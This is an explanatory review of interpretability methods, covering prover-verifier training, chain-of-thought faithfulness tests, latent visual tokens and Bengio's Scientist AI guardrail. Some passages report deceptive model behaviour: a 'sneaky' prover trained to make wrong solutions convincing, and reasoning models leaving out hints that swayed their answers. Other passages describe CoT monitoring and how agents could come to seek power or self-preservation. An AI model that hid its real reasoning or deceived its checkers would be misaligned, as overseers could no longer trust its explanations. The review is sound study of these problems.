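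Suppose three known patients lie at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10) in the model's internal space, and have risk scores of 1, 3 and 2. A new patient at (3, 4) is a mixture of the three with weights 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The method applies to models whose last step is linear, so the same weights give the new patient's score:

0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0

A patient at (8, 8) lies outside the triangle formed by the three chosen patients. The nearest mixture of those three is at (5, 5), about 4.2 units away. The doctor can tell from the size of this gap that the patients she chose don't explain the case well.

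### Naming factors that nobody labelled

The film recommender that Manderlier and colleagues studied represents each type of viewer by predicted ratings for 100 films. To name the types, the researchers gave a language model each type's full list, with titles and genres, in order of rating. They asked for a description of at most 100 words, based on what the films had in common. They also told the model to make the descriptions distinguish the types, and not to say that a type liked a film rated below 4.

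The researchers tried several language models, compared their descriptions for clarity, coherence and distinctiveness, and picked the model that did best. Its written reasoning helped them see how it had arrived at each description. These checks can reveal a vague name or two names that mean the same thing, but a fluent and distinctive name can still summarize 100 ratings poorly.

A stricter check would test whether people can use the name to predict ratings. They could read "The Thrill Seeker" and guess which of two films the type rates higher, using films that were not in the language model's input when it generated the name. If they were right in 45 of 50 pairs, the name would convey something about the type, but 26 would be close to chance and suggest that the name was of little use.

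### Training a model to write checkable solutions

All these methods either translate a structure after the model has learned it or fix its form in advance. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead trained a language model on school mathematics problems to write solutions that are easier to check.

A model trained only to get the right answers became more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

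The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trains in two roles. It is rewarded in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly. At the start of each new round, the verifier also trains on the latest incorrect solutions from the sneaky role.

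In the most effective version, the program subtracts the average verifier score from each score. Solutions at or below the average get −1. Those above it get their remaining score, with a plus sign if they suit the role and a minus sign if they don't. With invented scores, four solutions to one problem would earn these rewards:

| Solution | Verifier score | Score minus average | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
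|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Correct | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but earns −1 in the helpful role because it isn't convincing enough. This pushes the prover towards solutions that a weaker reader can follow.

Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only small models as judges. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those of the original model and more often correct. Contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky solutions, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this pilot study had design flaws. Training became unstable when the verifier used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and legibility was poor when the verifier was as large as the prover.

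Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. To avoid the loss, they train one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution in a checkable form. In their experiments with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the ordinary game. They found the rewritten solutions shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. They caution that their version of the ordinary game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the game's low score.

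Kim and Lee call a rewritten solution faithful if it has the same final answer as the original. The rewritten solution is still a post-hoc explanation, because the solver had already found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit for legible solutions in general. Such a solution only has to let the reader check the answer, as the path drawn through Fok and Weld's maze does.

### When a clear picture supports a wrong answer

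A readable explanation can persuade people of a wrong answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE*, through 19 studies with 950 participants in total. They compared two methods that use heat maps, GradCAM and BagNet, with two that use prototypes, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. In the first task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the explanation for one prediction, but not the species name, and judged whether the prediction was correct.

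| Method | Correct predictions that people believed (%) | Wrong predictions that people believed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as support for what one already believes. The study had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither an explanation nor a species name would have had nothing to judge. It therefore shows that people missed many errors despite the explanations, but not how much the explanations led them to believe the wrong predictions.

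Prototype methods can mislead users, who see two similar patches side by side and assume that the model matched them for the same reason a person would. ProtoTree's similarity scores were almost uncorrelated with people's ratings of the same pairs (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People could easily recognise each picture, but they could not tell by looking whether the model found the two alike.

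People's own sense of their understanding was also unreliable. They rated it between fair and good, then lowered the rating after learning their scores. They still valued the explanations, and wanted a model without them to be more accurate before they would switch to it, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and for hiding the similarity values that the models use. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because the originals were too complicated. In pilot studies, for example, people found ProtoTree's 511 decision points overwhelming. HIVE's results therefore apply to the simplified displays, and most of its participants were not bird experts.

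### Alternatives, confidence and a movable figure

One remedy is to show the explanations for several answers together. In HIVE's second task, people saw four explanations and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct species. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. When the model's own prediction was right, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, the figure for GradCAM fell to 26.4%, so comparing its explanations did little to help people find the right answer.

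The eye clinic's five maps show alternative readings of the same scan instead of a case for each diagnosis. A clinician can check the scan itself where the maps differ. HIVE's participants had no such independent check because they didn't know the birds.

Showing the model's confidence is simpler than showing a full explanation, and in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues it helped about as much. When the hidden structure is an imagined person, the display needs to make clear what the confidence number refers to. A model can assign a 90% probability that somebody would sit at the desk but only a 55% probability that the object there is a keyboard. A user who sees "90%" beside the imagined person could easily think it applies to the keyboard.

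A display can also let the user move the skeleton to see whether the label depends on it. Colamonaco and colleagues similarly let a user tell the model that a part does not resemble a given prototype. They also tried a version that rules out every prototype that conflicts with a corrected concept. This improved the other concepts on birds, but correcting concepts separately worked better on faces.

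Moving the skeleton doesn't show where a person would really sit, so a user who drags it to the wrong chair may replace a correct label with a wrong one.

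## Written and visual reasoning steps in current AI models

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a user asks for 17 × 24, the model might write "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68" and then give 408. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. People can read it directly, without the drawing or translation that a skeleton needs, but the model may have reached 408 some other way.

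### A text as the hidden structure

In the general formula, x is now the question, z the reasoning text and y the answer. The same network supplies both factors, p(z | x) for the text and p(y | x, z) for the answer. It writes the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), so the probability of the whole text is a product:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

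A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. No program can add up the answers over all of them, so the model usually writes one text and bases its answer on it.

Suppose a model writes a chain of thought for 17 × 24 before answering. The chain of thought is correct 80% of the time, and the model then gives the right answer in 95% of cases. The other 20% of the time it contains a mistake, but the model still answers correctly in a quarter of those cases. The overall probability of a right answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81. The model can recover from a mistake because it still has access to the question when it answers, so the chain of thought is not a strict bottleneck. The model could probably ignore the chain of thought for 2 + 3, but it may be unable to solve a problem with forty steps without one.

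### Explanations as latent variables in 2020

*Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to train with such texts. One task was to classify the opinion in a customer review. An explanation for "positive" might be that the word "wonderful" occurs within three words before "food". People had written only 70 to 203 explanations per dataset, so the method had to infer explanations for nearly all the training examples.

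Let e be the explanation. Because the sum over all explanations is too large, the method uses a generator, q(e | x, y), which receives the sentence and its correct label. It then maximises a quantity that can never exceed the log probability of the label:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, e) + log p(e | x) − log q(e | x, y)]

E_q is the average over the generator's explanations. The first term favours explanations that make the label likely. The second favours explanations that suit the sentence before the label is known, and the third favours variety.

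Suppose there are two explanations, equally probable before the label is known. The predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 with the first explanation and 0.2 with the second, so p(y | x) is 0.5 and its natural logarithm is −0.69. If the generator produces both explanations equally often, the bound is −0.92. Once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives the explanations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the generator produces them with these probabilities, the bound rises to −0.69, which equals ln p(y | x).

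Training alternates between two steps. In the E-step, the generator learns to reproduce the human explanations where they exist. For the other examples, its probabilities move towards those given by Bayes' rule, which depend on how well the current predictor does when given each explanation. In the M-step, the generator stays fixed and the predictor learns to infer the label from the sentence and the generated explanations.

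The generator needs a label as input, so the model can't use it to classify a new sentence. Zhou and colleagues found that explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or even misleading. Their model therefore retrieves 10 explanations that belong to similar sentences and predicts the label from those. The generator then writes an explanation for the user from the sentence and the predicted label.

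The explanation shown to the user is therefore post hoc, although the method treats explanations as latent variables during training. The retrieved explanations affect the prediction. On laptop reviews, they raised the F1 score from 72.4 to 75.2, and when the researchers randomly replaced 80% of the words in them, the score dropped to 70.9. But the user sees a generated explanation instead. In one example, a sentence mentions a journalist "taking her family on the bus". The label is that "journalist" is the woman's job, and the generated explanation is that the word "family" comes right after "her". This is true of the sentence but has nothing to do with her job. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can produce whatever seems to go with the label. They think their method partly reduces this risk, because the generated explanations also help train the predictor.

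### What a reward for the answer leaves out

Developers now commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes a text and an answer, and training makes the text more likely if the answer earns a high reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

E[reward] = Σ_z p(correct | x, z) · p(z | x) = p(correct | x)

The 2020 method bounds the logarithm of this probability from below. But it also trained its generator on explanations that people had written, which encouraged it to produce text a person would recognise. A reward for the answer alone does not encourage this.

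Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half the time it writes a full derivation and is right in 70% of cases. The other half of the time it writes abbreviations that nobody else can follow and is right in 80% of cases. The average reward is 0.75, so the derivations score 0.05 below average and the abbreviations 0.05 above, and training will make the abbreviations more common. This matches what Kirchner and colleagues saw when they rewarded only correctness.

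If a model can answer a question without written reasoning, any reasoning it writes receives the same average reward, so training doesn't favor a tidy derivation over an irrelevant one. There is more reason to expect written reasoning to matter on problems the model can't solve without it, though even there the reward doesn't require the text to be readable.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

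Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by asking it the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reinforcement learning on answers increased acknowledgement only modestly before the gains levelled off. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a long chain of thought may still be incomplete.

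Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and in 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A model's training method and family predicted this share better than its size did.

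The exact percentages depend on how researchers decide whether a text "acknowledges" a hint. In an earlier comparison, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gap of 50 points is too large to come from the choice of method.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. The gap could instead arise because a final answer is usually a short summary, and because a keyword can match a sentence that mentions the hint without admitting reliance on it. Either way, somebody who sees only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

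*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a paper on smaller models, rejects the assumption behind these tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its experiments, the hint was a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Such a hint can work in two ways. It can change the reasoning, which then leads to a different answer, or it can change the answer directly and leave the reasoning without any role. An evaluator could separate the two by keeping the text that the model wrote with the hint and deleting the hint itself. With invented numbers, the result might be:

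| Hint in the question | Reasoning text | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the hint | 0.10 |
| Yes | Written with the hint | 0.70 |
| No | Written with the hint | 0.60 |

The hint raises the probability by 0.60, and the text alone accounts for 0.50 of this, so the answer depends mostly on reasoning that the user can read. The text still doesn't show why the model reasoned that way, just as the drawing of a seated person doesn't show why the encoder inferred one. A student can check the argument without knowing about the professor, but an auditor can't tell from the text whether the model defers to authority. For the auditor's purpose, the omission is a serious failure even if the text determined the answer.

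### Whether a reader could reach the same answer

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) measures two properties that make written reasoning useful for monitoring a model. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. A language model scores both using a fixed prompt. The paper reports that the scores changed when the texts were deliberately degraded, and that several frontier models showed high monitorability on difficult benchmarks.

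These results are compatible with the hint experiments. After a hint has led a model to option B, the model can still write a complete and readable argument for B that would score well on both measures. A high coverage score shows that the argument is sufficient for the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it. A monitor doesn't always need the answer to depend on the written argument, though. Young describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that reasoning can be useful for monitoring if it correlates with safety-relevant behaviour, even when it doesn't exactly mirror the model's computation.

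Emmons and colleagues intend their scores to help developers track how design decisions affect monitorability. A good score for one model may not carry over to the next.

### Reasoning steps that a program can turn into pictures

Some kinds of reasoning, such as working out which of two objects is closer to the camera, are hard to do in words. *Chain-of-Visual-Thought* (Qin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lets a vision-language model insert into its reasoning about 20 continuous tokens, which are lists of numbers instead of words. Eight represent masks that outline objects, four represent depth, four represent edges, and four represent general visual features from a network called DINO.

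During training, the model learns to produce tokens from which other programs can reconstruct these kinds of visual information:

L = L_text + L_masks + L_depth + L_edges + L_DINO

L_text is the usual error in predicting the next word, and the other terms measure how far each reconstruction is from the output of a specialised vision network. After training, the model answers from the tokens without decoding them into images, but a program can decode the depth map if a user wants to see it.

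The decoder needs more than the tokens, however. For depth, it computes

D_i = softmax(T_i · F_iᵀ)

where T_i is one of the four depth tokens and F_i contains the features that Depth Anything, a separate depth-estimation network, finds across the image. The displayed map is the average of the four results. Much of its detail can therefore come from Depth Anything, whose features the language model doesn't receive when it answers. A sharp depth map on the screen is weak evidence that the model had equally sharp information about depth.

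The tokens did improve accuracy. On CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and distance, Qin and colleagues compared these versions of the same model:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.5 |
| New training data, no extra tokens | 76.6 |
| New training data, 16 empty tokens | 75.7 |
| 8 mask, 4 depth and 4 DINO tokens | 80.0 |
| 32 mask, 4 depth and 4 DINO tokens | 73.9 |

The training data account for 2.1 points of the 5.5-point gain. Extra computation can't explain the rest, because empty tokens with no visual training didn't help. But learning to reconstruct depth may have improved the whole network, so the model could answer better without using what is in the visually trained tokens. The only way to find out whether it uses them is to change them in the finished model.

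### Changing the visual tokens

Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna (2026) designed a standard set of such changes in *Ablate-to-Validate*. They keep the question, the image and the number of tokens the same, and replace the contents of the tokens with zeros, random numbers, copies of the first token or, where possible, the correct values. They ran the test on models they had trained to reason about depth and on three existing systems, including Chain-of-Visual-Thought. Across models and types of token, most of the improvement in accuracy remained when they corrupted the contents.

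Other groups found the same in related systems. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced every visual token in the model Monet with the same fixed set of numbers. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on one benchmark and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 on two others. The original tokens were also very similar from one image to the next, so they could hardly have described what was in each one.

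If the contents of the tokens don't matter, something else must produce the gain. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the tokens from that of the markers that show where the visual part begins and ends. They trained a model in a way that favored storing visual evidence in its tokens, then compared it with two earlier designs. Across six versions of these models, changing the contents of the tokens changed average accuracy by at most 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested questions that a model answered correctly with the visual part and incorrectly without it. In most versions of two of the designs, keeping the markers but deleting everything between them preserved 78% to 100% of these correct answers.

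The markers thus seem to account for most of the gain in those models. Unlike the comma in the beer reviews, they don't encode the answer. Guo and colleagues associate the gain with control over the output format and with a narrower focus on parts of the image while the model generates the visual tokens. A picture decoded from the tokens would not show the user any of this.

The researchers also tried using the tokens in place of the image. One model was right 84.5% of the time with the image and 22.8% without it. When they removed the image but supplied the tokens the model had produced while it had the image, accuracy rose to 27.6%, closing less than 8% of the gap. This estimate comes from a small set of examples, and Guo and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence.

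### Why the models bypass their own tokens

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training data. In most datasets, the intermediate picture is a crop of the original image. The model already has the original, so a token that describes the crop adds almost no new information. A model trained with such tokens and another trained with meaningless placeholders both reached 79% accuracy.

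They then hid the relevant part of the original image, so that only the tokens contained it. A model trained this way learned to use the tokens, scoring 75% with correct tokens and 59% with zeros in their place. When nothing was hidden, the scores had been 79% and 80%.

A more realistic test used Tetris-like shapes. The model had to work out how one shape had been rotated and apply the same rotation to another. The intermediate picture showed the rotation. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

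| Tokens given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Derived from the correct intermediate picture | 0.86 |
| Generated by the model | 0.33 |
| Derived from an unrelated intermediate picture | 0.30 |
| Zeros | 0.25 |

The first and last rows show that the model depends on the tokens. The second row shows that it can't yet produce useful ones, and a model trained with placeholders did just as well, at 0.34. Better data would therefore solve only part of the problem. The tokens the models generate tend to resemble one another and lie far from the correct ones.

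*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses a training method called ReaLVR to address how much a model's answers depend on its tokens. The paper measures this dependence by replacing one token at a time and recording how much the log probability of the correct answer falls. After training with ReaLVR, the answers depended more on the tokens the model attended to most.

Li and colleagues return to written reasoning steps. They used a language model to describe each intermediate picture in the training data, then trained a model to write such descriptions before answering. The trained model scored 85.9% on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, compared with 83.3% for Monet. To test whether the answer depended on the text, they had another model rewrite the text so that it led to a wrong conclusion, and accuracy fell to 22.5%.

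This is much more than the half-point change for Monet's tokens, but the rewritten text argued for a wrong answer, while the replacement tokens were meaningless. A fairer comparison would replace the text with irrelevant sentences, or the tokens with ones that favour a wrong answer. Guo and colleagues did something close to the second when they swapped tokens between examples. The model switched to the other example's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance, so the difference between words and tokens is probably real.

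### Pictures that the user can see

Some models draw a picture before they answer, so the user can see the same picture as the model. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) examines one such model, ThinkMorph, which generates its picture from random noise in 49 steps. The table shows the percentage of questions ThinkMorph answered correctly when given different pictures. In VSP, the planning task, a model has to reach a destination while avoiding obstacles such as frozen lakes.

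| Picture | Planning (VSP) | VisPuzzle | BLINK-Jigsaw | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, 49 steps | 72.2 | 71.8 | 63.3 | 81.3 |
| Rough, 8 steps | 69.7 | 72.3 | 68.0 | 81.3 |
| Very rough, 1 step | 39.0 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 |
| Copy of the input | 27.3 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 82.3 |
| None | 24.2 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 81.0 |

On the planning task, the model's answer depends heavily on the picture. Removing the picture might lower accuracy because the model has never had to work without one, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason, because accuracy with rough versions rises as the drawing becomes clearer. On the other three tasks, the same model's pictures make almost no difference to its answers. A user who had seen the model plan a route could not tell from a drawing for one of these tasks that it had little effect on the answer.

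*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL. The models could use a separate program to mark objects, draw lines or enlarge part of an image, and then continue reasoning from the result. The benchmark's 1,200 problems exclude those that a model could solve from a written description. In some runs, the program returned a natural-looking but wrong picture.

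| Model | Words only (%) | With drawings (%) | With wrong drawings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 38.7 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

In problems about 3D scenes, wrong drawings lowered accuracy by an average of 13.6 points, so the models did rely on the drawings. On geometry problems, however, GPT-5.5 did better without drawings. It was right 81% of the time with words only, 46% with its drawings and 55% with wrong ones. Yan and colleagues found that the models usually requested a relevant drawing, and that the clearest weakness was the drawing program's failure to carry out the request accurately.

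### Objects and lanes in a driving system

A driving system can also place a visible structure between its input and its output. The input x is data from cameras and other sensors, z is a map of the detected vehicles, people and lanes, and the output y is the planned path. Engineers can check the map against a recording of the street.

A map that shows only known types of object will miss some things that matter, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer's gesture. A designer who wants the car to respond to such things has a reason to add a side channel that passes the sensor data straight to the planner.

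An engineer can test how the planner uses the map by editing it in two ways. Suppose the car slows down for a cyclist. If the engineer deletes the cyclist from the map and the car still slows down, the planner has detected the danger through the side channel. If the engineer instead adds a cyclist to the map of an empty road and the car slows down, the planner responds to the map. Both can be true of the same car. In that case the map influences the plan, but the car may still slow down when the map shows no cyclist.

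### Scientist AI

The systems described so far infer a structure for one question at a time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system whose main purpose would be to infer explanations. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and its other part would use these theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The latent structure z would be a theory about the hidden causes of what people have observed.

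The proposal is motivated by the danger of AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Developers may specify a goal badly, or a system may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. Almost any goal can also give an agent a reason to preserve itself and acquire power. Bengio and colleagues argue that much of the benefit of AI doesn't require agents, and that understanding the world is inherently safer than acting on it. They therefore want to train a system to explain events rather than to please or imitate people.

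Their other main premise is that the system should keep track of its uncertainty. In the standard Bayesian form, it would average over theories:

p(answer | question, data) = Σ_theory p(answer | question, theory) · p(theory | data)

One proposed use is as a guardrail that checks the actions of an AI agent. Suppose an agent wants to install an update on a hospital's computers. One theory, with a probability of 0.9, is that the update is harmless, and it puts the risk of serious damage at 0.001. Another, with a probability of 0.1, is that the update will switch off some alarms, and it puts the risk at 0.3. The average is

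0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031

If the hospital accepts a risk of at most 1%, the guardrail blocks the update. A system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it. The staff could also read the second theory and check the alarms, which is more useful than having only a number to accept or reject.

Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be interpretable, as human scientific theories tend to be. People or another AI system could request the justification for each step. They also propose uses in scientific research and in designing safer AI systems.

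This approach faces several of the difficulties described earlier. Averaging protects against overconfidence only if the system has considered a theory close enough to the truth, and Steinhardt's examples show that a model can predict well even when it has no such theory. The system may also interpret a theory written in ordinary words differently than its readers do. Bengio and colleagues discuss the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

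Another objection is that a system without goals can still influence the world through its answers, especially if a guardrail's answer determines what an agent may do. The proposal addresses this by keeping the training objective independent of real-world interactions and restricting the system to counterfactual questions. Training would then not reward the system for giving an answer that made its own prediction come true.

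The paper sets out a research plan in which a neural network would approximate an average over every theory, because no computer can calculate that average exactly. The best possible solution to the training objective gives the right probabilities, but a real network may not reach it. Its errors could be largest for rare and dangerous events, on which it has the least data. The guardrail would then display a sensible theory about the alarms beside a probability that the theory doesn't justify.
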